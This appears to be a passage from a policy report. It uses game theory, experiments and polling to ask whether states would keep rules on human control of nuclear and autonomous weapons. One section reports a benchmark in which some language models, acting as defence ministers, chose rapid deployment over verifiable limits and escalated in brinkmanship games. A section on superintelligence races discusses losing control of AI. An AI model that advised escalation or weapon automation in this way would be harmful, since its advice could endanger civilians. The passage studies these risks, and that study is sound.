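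Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the nuclear retaliation system Perimeter, later said keeping it secret was utter stupidity, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The system could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it. The owner of any secret machine for nuclear retaliation likewise risks an accident without gaining deterrence. This makes secretly breaking human-control rules less tempting for nuclear weapons than for drones, which can benefit from surprise.

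Besides deterring an attack, a system like Perimeter could make a launch on a false warning less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less need to act on a doubtful warning. The system could also add a different kind of accident, but a government might reasonably conclude that it was safer with the system than without it.

### Rulers who distrust their officers

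A launch order passes through people who may refuse it. Feaver asks whether officers would recognise an authentic order as legal, and whether the crews at the end of the chain of command would carry it out. In a democracy, their judgement is partly a safeguard, but a ruler who fears disloyalty may see it as a weakness and prefer machines that obey every order. Using machines would also leave fewer staff who could later reveal what happened.

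A state can bypass its missile crews without AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's General Staff could launch land-based missiles remotely from its command centres, without the commanders and crews below it. A rule as narrow as the Lima statement would let a ruler automate every step after his decision.

Distrust becomes more dangerous when the ruler also fears a disarming strike. A president who trusts the generals can authorize them in advance to use the arsenal. A dictator who does not trust them must risk either the arsenal becoming useless when he dies or a general using it against his wishes while he is alive, and an automatic system avoids both risks.

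North Korea's ruler may have a reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 of them. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic launch once an attack endangers command and control, according to Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*. Bennett adds that the United States hit about 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the recent war, and that many senior Iranians died. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the constitution North Korea published in November 2026 strengthens Kim Jong Un's personal authority over nuclear forces. "Automatic" launch does not have to involve a machine, since officers could have standing orders to fire. But a machine would clearly be useful to a ruler who wants nobody else to control the weapons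 and also wants them fired if he dies.

A suspicious ruler might equally fear the machine, because it would obey whoever seized its controls and he would have to trust the engineers who wrote its software. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were unsure how Xi Jinping would view such a machine, since he has concentrated power in his own hands and would have to be willing to trust an AI's judgement.

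### Air defence and small drones

The fear of an accident restrains owners much less when a weapon does less damage. Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation was much stronger for air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads than for offensive weapons. Defenders had very little time to use these missiles, which would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. That would have put less pressure on both sides to escalate than an explosion on enemy soil. Eisenhower still hesitated because the weapons threatened allies. He needed Canada's cooperation, so he had to take harm to Canadians seriously, but a government does not have that reason to avoid harming an enemy's civilians.

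Most air defences today fire conventional missiles, so mistakes do even less harm. Suppose automation adds a 5 per cent chance per period of an accident that lowers the owner's payoff by 2, perhaps by shooting down one of the owner's own aircraft. The expected loss is 0.1, and a g of 0.5 falls only to 0.4. If missiles arrive faster than a person can react, keeping a person in control also means losing some of what the system is meant to protect.

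Small armed drones are even harder to restrain through self-interest. A faulty one may be wasted or hit its owner's troops, but much of the harm is likely to fall on people near the target. Even a 10 per cent chance of an accident that causes a loss of 2 to the owner lowers g by only 0.2, so the owner will automate if it expects a clear gain on the battlefield. The main exception is Scharre's case of a fault in many weapons at once, which could make the owner's loss much larger.

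Self-interest is therefore a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, at least for a state that trusts its forces to survive an attack, but a weak one for air defences or small drones, which states have the most reason to automate soon.

### Restraint on superintelligence

Two recent models extend the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In these models, the parties promise not to build such a system, or at least to pause, and break that promise by racing ahead. As with a nuclear accident, the damage from a failure would reach the party that caused it.

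The main premise of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, racing is dangerous even for the leader. Rivals might attack before the leader finished. The leader might also lose control of a system more powerful than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country, which would make a coup far easier.

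They assign each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when p is 1/9 or more, so a state could put the chance that its rival was cheating at almost 89 per cent and still do better by complying.

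This result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose as an illustration and did not measure. If that payoff were 9, a state would have reason to hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Their own example shows how fear of a rival can lead a state to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead.

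Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve each state's interests. In their model, a state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and safely, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C if the winner loses control. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that paused has none.

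Take two equally capable states with W = 1, so that losing the race safely is worth nothing. At the lower level of technological uncertainty that the model considers, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The outcome depends on C:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | What each state prefers |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | To race, whatever the other does |
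| About 1.6 to 8.9 | To pause if the other pauses, and race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | To pause, whatever the other does |

The middle range is the only one in which either state needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise. Above 8.9, a state would keep pausing even if it discovered that the other had secretly broken its promise.

When one state is well ahead in the model, self-interest can lead it to keep the rule while its rival breaks it. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to about 62 per cent, but that is still a good chance, and pausing avoids some of the risk of catastrophe. The weaker state prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses improves its chance of winning.

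Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly see a loss of control as very harmful, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These signs of concern do not show whether any government would put C above 1.6, let alone 8.9. The pause in the model is also temporary, so a state that pauses can still win the race later, whereas a permanent ban would remove that prize for both states. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can change its decision after learning what the other did.

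## The view that repeated dealing sustains compliance despite poor information

A state that faces the same rival year after year can respond to any breach it discovers. Theorists of repeated games argue that a party can be deterred from breaking the rules, even when g is positive, because it could lose the rival's compliance for a long time if caught. This deterrence requires patience and some chance that the rival finds out, but not trust or an outside enforcer.

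### How often a rival must notice

Suppose that at the end of every period each party sees whether the other complied. Both follow a simple plan, which game theorists call grim trigger: comply until somebody breaches, then breach for ever. Under the payoff table, a party that complies gets 1 every period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaches gets 1 + g once and 0 from then on. Complying is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

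δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5, δ must be at least one third, so even a fairly impatient government would keep the rule. The threat is credible because once one side starts breaching permanently, the other does better by breaching too.

Now suppose that breaches are hidden, and that a rival learns of one with probability d in each period in which it happens. There are no false alarms yet. A party that breaches for one period gains g. With probability d it loses the rival's compliance from the next period on, which was worth 1 per period, or δ/(1 − δ) today. It therefore complies when g ≤ d × δ/(1 − δ), that is, when

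d ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

| Lowest d that deters a breach | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **g = 0.1** | 1.1% | 4.3% | 10% |
| **g = 0.5** | 5.6% | 21.4% | 50% |
| **g = 2** | 22.2% | 85.7% | None is enough |

The figure of 5.6 per cent is lower than most people would guess. If a period is a year, a state that cheated continuously could expect to go undiscovered for about 18 years and would still do no better than by complying. But if d is zero, the condition fails for every positive g, however patient the parties are. Pessimists who say nobody can detect a change of software are claiming that d is very close to zero, and the difference between 0 and 5 per cent matters far more here than the difference between 50 and 100.

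Late evidence supports compliance much better than no evidence. Altmann expected the recordings of an attack to reach inspectors only after months. If every breach is discovered after T periods, a party can gain g in each of them before it loses anything, and it complies when δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, the party complies for delays of up to ten years if δ = 0.9, but only up to one year if δ = 0.5.

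All this assumes that the victim's losses do not reveal the breach. If a party that complied alone could see its payoff of −1 every year, it would soon know that the other had broken the rules. The assumption is reasonable for weapons in peacetime, when the loss is worse prospects in a war that may never come. A company notices when it falls behind a rival, but that does not prove a breach, because the rival may have better engineers. The formula also assumes that there is a next period in which to retaliate, which would be false if a secretly automated force could win outright.

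### What false alarms do to an honest deal

Suppose that A and B both comply, but each party's intelligence service independently raises a false alarm about the other in one year out of ten. At least one false alarm then occurs in 19 per cent of years. If both parties see every alarm and any alarm sets off permanent retaliation, the deal lasts about five years on average, even though neither party cheats. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, calculate that with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the parties get only about 37 per cent of what unbroken compliance would bring them.

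Shorter retaliation wastes less of the value of compliance. If the same alarms catch 90 per cent of real breaches and g = 0.5, one year of mutual breach after each alarm, followed by a return to compliance, is enough to deter cheating, and the parties keep about 85 per cent of the full value. Theorists call a strategy forgiving if it returns to compliance after retaliating, and lenient if it does not always retaliate after a single bad signal.

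This works because the alarms are reliable. If an alarm instead occurred in 5 per cent of years when the rival is honest and in 15 per cent when it cheats, a breach would raise the chance of an alarm by ten percentage points, nearly twice the 5.6 per cent in the table. But under permanent retaliation, the deal would break down within about ten years even without a breach. That reduces its value from 10 to 5.3, so a party has less to lose and breaches. Shorter retaliation would deter it even less.

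### When each side sees only its own evidence

So far both parties have seen every alarm. Real governments keep their intelligence secret, so neither party knows what the other has seen. Game theorists call this private monitoring. The classic example comes from the economist George Stigler's 1964 study of firms that agree to keep their prices high. A firm can secretly offer a discount to some customers. Its competitors observe only their own sales, which fall both when somebody cheats and when demand is weak.

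In 1991 Hitoshi Matsushima proved that cooperation can collapse completely under these conditions, even with very accurate signals. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives a short version of the proof. Applied to a human-control rule, it runs as follows:

1. A and B both plan to comply this year, and to retaliate next year if they get a bad signal.
2. A gets a bad signal about B. Since A believes that B is following the plan, it puts the signal down to noise.
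3. The two parties' errors are independent, so A cannot infer from its own signal what B has seen. It expects the same behaviour from B next year as it would have expected after a good signal.
4. A's best choice for next year is therefore the same too, and it ignores the signal. Retaliating would only give B a reason to retaliate in turn.
5. B can foresee this. A breach would cost it nothing, so B breaches, and by the same reasoning so does A.

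Better intelligence does not solve the problem. Even if signals are right 99.9 per cent of the time, A still thinks a mistake is more likely than a breach, because A considers a breach impossible. Grim trigger works again only if signals are never wrong.

Matsushima's result depends on that certainty, and few intelligence services are certain that a rival is honest. The result also assumes that the parties never randomize and that they ignore information with no bearing on what the other will do. In the earlier example of how fear spreads, 5 per cent of possible rivals were hostile and always breached. If A starts from that estimate and gets a bad signal that is 90 per cent accurate, the chance that B has breached rises to about 32 per cent, and A has good reason to respond. A little suspicion can therefore help to enforce the rule when the parties meet repeatedly, although it undermined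 the rule when they met once.

Theorists have built equilibria on this idea in which each party randomizes at the outset between grim trigger and breaching throughout, in proportions that make a bad signal worth acting on. Patience can undermine these equilibria, because a party that cares a lot about the future would rather overlook a bad signal than risk the relationship. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that this happens at a discount factor of δ = 0.9 in their game. The usual remedy is to divide the game into several strands and play each only once every few rounds, which makes the parties effectively less patient, but it is hard to imagine two defence ministries doing this.

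The parties can also address this problem by getting their evidence from the same source. When A's signal is closely correlated with B's, A can be fairly sure after a bad signal that B expects retaliation, so it makes sense for A to retaliate. A captured drone displayed in a neutral capital would have this effect, as would a published finding by treaty inspectors. This is an argument for Altmann's scheme regardless of how much the inspectors discover. Even if both governments' spies already suspected the breach, an announcement would let each government act on the suspicion knowing that the other had heard the announcement too.

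The parties can also tell each other what they have seen. Kandori and Matsushima, and separately Compte, showed in 1998 that public reports of private signals can restore cooperation. Under their method, no party has a reason to lie, because its own payoff does not depend on what it reports. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, cite a study of an American sugar-refining cartel whose members met weekly, partly to establish whether anybody had cheated. Cartels of citric acid, lysine and vitamin makers went to great lengths to share their sales figures, and used sales between firms to move profits to members who were owed them. Governments would find such openness harder, since a state that reveals what it knows about a rival's software may also reveal how it found out.

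### Retaliating by lottery

Some equilibria work without communication or shared evidence. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each party's strategy is the best it can do whatever the other party has seen. Neither party has to guess what the other has seen, so Matsushima's problem does not arise.

Wolitzky shows how to construct one. With g = 0.5, a loss of 1 for a party that complies alone, δ = 0.9 and signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, the method gives these instructions to both parties:

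- Start by complying. After each bad signal, switch to breaching with a probability of about 8.5 per cent.
- Once breaching, return to compliance after each good signal with a probability of about 17 per cent.

These chances make the other party exactly indifferent between complying and breaching in every period, so it is willing to follow the same instructions. Each party gets about 94 per cent of the value of unbroken compliance, compared with 37 per cent under grim trigger with equally noisy signals that both could see. If signals were perfect, the first probability would fall to 5.6 per cent, which is also the lowest useful detection probability, because a small chance of punishment for a breach that is always detected deters as well as certain punishment for one that is rarely detected.

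The weakness of this solution is that an indifferent party has no reason to do its part. A general who has just seen a bad signal is supposed to let a lottery decide whether to automate the air defences, although either choice would serve his country equally well. Any small consideration, such as the cost of the software or a minister's dislike of the rival, could determine his choice instead. The other side would then no longer face the penalty that made it comply. Wolitzky calls the realism of these strategies debatable for much the same reason.

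Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers a large population that uses such a strategy and in which a few members try something else. In the prisoner's dilemma, members who breach whenever breaching is among the best choices do better than the rest and take over, and members who always breach then displace them. Cooperation can be stable if the signals are sufficiently correlated or the parties keep reporting them to each other, but Heller found no known mechanism that makes it stable when errors are independent and the parties cannot communicate. The result applies only loosely to two nuclear powers, because they are not a population in which successful strategies spread. It fits companies better, since they copy what works for their competitors.

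Belief-free strategies also depend on the exact value of the discount factor, δ. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) require the same strategy to remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with private, independent signals, only perpetual breach passes this test. They suggest that the test suits countries and firms, whose members differ in how patient they are. A rule that relies on an exact δ may therefore fail after an election, even if both the old and new governments care a great deal about the future. They also concede that fully independent errors are a special case. Two intelligence services that watch the same exercises and read the same technical journals will make some of the same mistakes.

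### How much information is enough

Folk theorems show that patient parties can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. For a long time, theorists could prove one for private monitoring only under restrictive conditions. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) established a version for parties that can exchange free messages. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) contains the most general result for two parties. It requires no communication, only that each party can receive enough different signals, and it covers all but exceptional cases.

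The theorem therefore shows that private information does not make compliance impossible in principle, but it is much less useful to a negotiator. It takes the quality of the signals as given and assumes that δ can be as close to 1 as necessary, which may be closer than any government's δ. It also proves that a suitable pair of strategies exists without giving two rivals a way to agree on it. Breach by both sides in every period remains an equilibrium.

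Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, address the more practical question of how much patience can make up for how little information. They prove that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √( [δ/(1 − δ)] × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

The gain is what a party would get per period, on average, by breaching whenever its strategy required it to comply. Detectability measures how much a breach changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by that probability under compliance. If an alarm has a 5 per cent chance under compliance and 15 per cent under a breach, detectability is 0.1²/0.05 + 0.1²/0.95, or about 0.21. The variance of payoffs is included because noisy evidence deters breaches only if it sometimes has consequences, and a party whose payoff never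 varied would never be facing retaliation.

For two parties that at any time either both comply or both breach, let x be the share of the time that they spend in mutual breach, with later periods counting for less. The bound then simplifies to x ≥ g²(1 − δ)/(δ × detectability). With g = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it gives these limits:

| Chance of an alarm if the rival breaches | Detectability | Least time in mutual breach |
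|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 15% | 0.21 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.053 | 53% |
| 7% | 0.0084 | All of it: no compliance is possible |

More patient parties can sustain more compliance. At δ = 0.99, parties in the last row might comply up to 70 per cent of the time. These figures are upper limits, and the parties may comply less often if their signals are private.

The table also shows why the earlier requirement of 5.6 per cent was so mild. If false alarms never happen, any alarm proves a violation, and detectability is infinite however rarely alarms occur. A recording that no longer matches its code would be close to proof, because a compliant state would struggle to explain it. An unusually fast reaction by an air-defence battery is much weaker evidence, because a well-trained crew might have managed it. Designers of human-control rules should prefer rare evidence that is hard to explain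 away to frequent evidence that is ambiguous.

Parties could try to learn more from weak signals by collecting them for many years before deciding whether to retaliate. This averages out the noise, but it also makes any one breach less likely to change the decision, and therefore less risky. The bound accounts for such long reviews. It also holds if a neutral mediator collects every signal from both sides and advises each privately. A hotline or joint commission can help the parties coordinate on the evidence they have, but it would not change the limits in the table unless it also brought in new evidence.

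Sustaining compliance among more parties takes more information. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2026) proves that cooperation fails when monitoring yields too little information per player relative to the rate at which players discount the future. The talks on autonomous weapons involve 128 states, and a monitoring scheme that could supply enough evidence to sustain compliance between two of them might supply far too little for all.

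### What people do in the laboratory

Ordinary people should fail to cooperate under private monitoring if doing so required a solution as intricate as the theorists'. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this at New York University with 206 participants, who played a prisoner's dilemma for money in randomly matched pairs. After each round the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending, which has the same effect as δ = 0.9. The temptation was about 0.36 on the scale used here. One group saw the other player's actual choices. In a second group, both players saw all the signals, which were right 90 per cent of the time. In the third group the signals were equally noisy, but each player saw only the signal about the other.

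| Last four games | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 65% | 46% |
| Shared noisy signals | 73% | 58% |
| Private noisy signals | 61% | 46% |

The players with private signals cooperated as much as those who saw everything, and they did so by tolerating some bad signals. The researchers estimated that about half of the strategies with private signals were lenient in this way, compared with a third when players saw actual choices, although the samples were too small to be sure of that difference. Roughly a fifth of the players seem to have kept a running tally of good and bad signals and cooperated as long as it did not turn negative. Players' responses to a single signal did not match the simplest belief-free equilibrium, so they were probably not solving the problem the way theorists do. Private information evidently does not make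 cooperation collapse, but a cooperation rate of 46 per cent would be poor compliance with a rule against automating weapons, and more than a quarter of the players with private signals appear to have defected throughout.

Worse signals reduced cooperation much more in an experiment at the University of Tokyo. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) reports how 108 students played with private signals that were right 90 per cent of the time in some games and 60 per cent in others. The chance of the game ending was only 1 in 30 per round and the temptation was about 0.22, so cooperation should have been easier than in New York. The students cooperated in 67 per cent of rounds with the more accurate signals and in 36 per cent with the less accurate ones.

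In the kind of equilibrium that the researchers consider, players have to react more strongly to a bad signal when signals are poor, because cheating is less likely to trigger one. A bad signal should have reduced the students' chance of cooperating by 24 percentage points when signals were good and by 94 points when they were poor. The actual reductions were 51 and 17 points. When signals were good, the students punished more than they needed to, and when signals were poor, they punished so little that the other player did better by defecting. People who distrust their information hesitate to act on it, which is usually sensible but gives others an opportunity to cheat. Governments with only vague evidence about a rival's software might well hesitate in the same way.

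How much private signals matter seems to depend on the stakes. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private monitoring revisited*, varied the payoffs and found that players cooperated less with private signals than with shared ones only when cooperation was costly and brought little benefit. The players in New York could give their partner a benefit 3.8 times as large as the cost to themselves, which may help explain why private signals did not reduce their cooperation. Private signals would be more likely to weaken compliance with a human-control rule that gave up a large military advantage for a slight gain in safety.

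Talking helped a great deal if it continued. Dvorak and Fehrler let some pairs chat freely before the first round only, some before every round, and some not at all. With noisy signals, whether shared or private, cooperation started high and then declined quickly among pairs who chatted once, but stayed high among those who chatted before every round. Many players with private signals truthfully told their partners what they had seen. The Lima statement of 2024 resembles the single chat, and this experiment suggests that a regular channel for raising suspicions would do more to sustain such a promise than another summit declaration.

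These players differed from governments in important ways. They knew the exact payoffs, error rate and chance of another round, whereas a government has to guess them. Players in New York also saw the full record of choices and signals after every game, so over a dozen or so games they could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. Governments get few repetitions and rarely find out whether a signal was wrong. The participants earned about $33 on average and did not risk losing a war. Higher stakes might make a government quicker to retaliate or more afraid to, and we can't tell which from games played for such small sums. Each player also decided alone, while a state's response to a bad signal has to pass through agencies that may disagree about what it means. Finally, nobody outside a pair could hear of a breach and later refuse to deal with the cheat, as other states or customers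 might.

The experiments are better evidence about the theory than about how states behave. They show that people can keep cooperating under private information without working out an elaborate equilibrium, and that how much they cooperate depends heavily on how accurate the signals are.

### What AI models choose

Governments may increasingly take advice on such decisions from AI systems. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented scenarios based on simple two-player games. In one scenario, the model is the defence minister of a medium-sized state and must choose between verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while its main rival faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

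In the 490 scenarios of this type, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average. The average conceals enormous differences:

| Model | Both copies cooperate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

The models also often failed to cooperate in assurance games, the kind that a human-control rule creates when g is negative. They cooperated 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.2 cooperated in most prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of the time in assurance games.

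The models also chose differently when Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, picking the self-interested equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A military staff that gave a model a bare payoff table might get different advice from one that described the same decision in words. The researchers also added institutions to the scenarios for six of the models. A trusted mediator who recommended a choice to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games. Messages between the players helped on average but backfired in games of brinkmanship, where the models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and mutual disaster rose from 6 to 26 per cent.

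Each scenario was a single decision, so the results do not show how a model would respond to a bad signal after years of apparent compliance. The weapons scenario also offered verifiable limits, which removes much of the problem of hidden breaches. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may choose differently. The tested models differed so much that a rival who knew which one a government consulted could better estimate how likely that government was to keep its promise.

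## The view that reputation, taboo and costly signals can hold a rule

Several things besides a rival's retaliation can deter a state from breaking a human-control rule. Third countries may stop trusting a state that they have seen cheat. Leaders and officers may refuse to give a decision to a machine because they believe that doing so is wrong. A government can also arrange in advance to suffer a loss if it breaks the rule. Diplomats tend to call all of these "norms", but secrecy weakens some of them far more than others.

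### Reputation in other dealings

A government known for keeping its word finds it easier to get loans, allies and trade agreements. If it promises human control and others discover that it has automated its weapons, even countries that never feared those weapons may trust it less. Suppose its other dealings are worth r per period, and that they end for good, together with the rival's compliance, once a breach comes out. The condition from the repeated game then becomes

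d ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δ(1 + r)).

With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, deterring a breach took a 5.6 per cent chance of detection per year. With r = 4, a 1.1 per cent chance is enough. But if d is zero, no value of r deters a breach, because an undetected breach does not damage a state's reputation. A given d is also harder to achieve in this formula, because third countries must hear of the breach and believe it, and a rival may keep its evidence secret.

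r is probably not large. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, each for a different kind of agreement. If observers see a state break a promise because it had become burdensome, they learn little about whether the state will keep its others. Douglas Gibler found in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances, but this penalty was in the same field as the breach. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel (2009) offer some evidence that trust spreads from one field to another. They found that pairs of countries that shared more environmental treaties also held more of each other's financial assets, although countries on good terms may do more of both.

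A state caught breaking a rule on weapons software would therefore probably suffer most in later arms-control talks and much less in trade. A government with a record of broken promises would suffer even less. A state that breaks the rule secretly can also earn an excellent reputation by keeping every promise that others can check.

### Acts that leaders refuse on principle

A taboo stops people from doing something because they think it wrong or would be ashamed of it. Let m be the weight a leader gives this feeling. The temptation is then g − m, whether or not anybody finds out. With g = 0.5 and m = 0.7, it falls to −0.2, even if d is zero. Fear of public disgrace works more like reputation, since it fades if the leader expects to keep the violation secret.

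Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case for such a taboo in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. The armies it was fighting had none, so Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain its restraint. American leaders resented the taboo, which suggests that they felt bound by it. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that people think of them as different from conventional ones.

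Richard Price made a similar argument in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Many weapons kill cruelly, so cruelty alone does not explain why states singled out gas, and Price doubted that its limited usefulness or the fear of retaliation did either. He argued that states came to see using gas as the mark of an uncivilised country, so a leader who used it would give up the claim to lead a civilised one.

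When a weapon goes unused, it is hard to tell whether the reason is a taboo or a lack of military value. Before the Gulf War, Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. By his own account, they found that badly damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed the study to the defence secretary and then had it destroyed. Destroying it suggests a taboo, but the weapons also seem to have been of little military use.

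Survey experiments try to separate the two by varying the military gain and keeping the rest of the story the same. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and became much more willing when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying the target. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Because a breach that nobody sees sets no precedent, this fear is a weak reason to keep a rule that a state can break in secret.

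In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a harder choice (Stanford News, 2017). In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either march on Tehran or drop an atomic bomb. About 60 per cent supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers, according to Sagan's summary in The Harvard Crimson (2017). *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports that a majority put American troops and war aims first even when the bomb would kill millions.

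*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a version of this experiment with 2,957 American adults, recruited online in 2024. The researchers varied the number of soldiers who would die in a ground war. When they gave no number, 13.8 per cent of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the number was 40,000, the highest tested, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. The aversion is real, since half the respondents still refused the smaller strike at 40,000 deaths, but many people would set it aside to save enough soldiers.

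Foreign publics may not strongly condemn a country that uses nuclear weapons either. A researcher writing in Lawfare ran experiments in the United States and India and found that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported using nuclear weapons against targets that had none. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the strike.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the invented scenarios in these surveys leave out real political stakes, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that problems in the theory behind such research limit what it can explain about nuclear restraint. Tannenwald's evidence also concerns leaders, who would have to give the order and live with it, whereas survey respondents only answer a question. Even so, the surveys are evidence against the hope that public revulsion would stop a leader who saw a large military gain.

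### The humanitarian case for a norm of human control

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, thinks a taboo could develop against machines that decide to kill. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), he called this taboo "nascent" and pointed out that other treaties had begun as informal norms and stigma, but he still wanted a verifiable ban. In *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021), he argued that states should stop trying to define and count a forbidden class of weapons, because nobody can see from outside how far a weapon depends on a person. He wanted them to accept a binding duty to keep humans in control of force instead. The article does not explain how anyone would verify this duty, and Sauer expected the Geneva talks to produce a non-binding text at best.

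His moral argument is that an algorithm that kills a person treats the victim as a data point. This applies to soldiers as much as civilians, even if the machine never hits the wrong target. Making machines more reliable reduces the fear of accidents but not this objection, which gives a taboo an advantage over self-interest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva talks in 2016 that there was broad agreement on the need for human control, but governments still had to settle how much and what kind. In 2021 it recommended binding rules that would forbid unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and would restrict the rest by type of target, place and duration. Most of the law of war has no inspectors, so armies apply it through training, discipline and prosecution, and they could apply the committee's proposed rules the same way.

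Supporters can also point out that many governments already accept the principle for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, a state could make most of these statements without intending to comply.

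A taboo is easier to keep when everybody can recognise a violation. Any nuclear explosion in war would be a recognisable violation, but what Sauer's duty requires depends on context. A frigate on the open sea may fire automatically at incoming missiles for short periods, while a tank in a city needs a person to trigger every shell. Between these cases, an officer could extend the automatic mode a little at a time without ever feeling that he had broken the rule.

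The American commitment at the time was also conditional. In March 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", except where events move faster than people can react. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Someone who would delegate because a rival did regards delegation as undesirable, which is much weaker than a taboo.

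Opinion polls show broad opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2018 Ipsos polled about 500 to 1,000 adults in each of 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. Ipsos explained that autonomous weapons, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about using them in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, up from 56 per cent in 2016. Sauer reports opposition of 52 to 60 per cent in the United States, Russia and China, and notes that the main reason people gave was moral. Ipsos again found 61 per cent opposed when it repeated the question in 28 countries at the end of 2020.

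The question did not mention that rivals might have such weapons or that the weapons might save soldiers' lives. When Michael Horowitz added details like these in two experiments with Americans in 2016, support for autonomous weapons rose considerably, as support for nuclear strikes did in the Iran scenario. All these polls were also taken before the mass use of drones in Ukraine, which may have moved opinion either way.

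### Whether a taboo survives delegation

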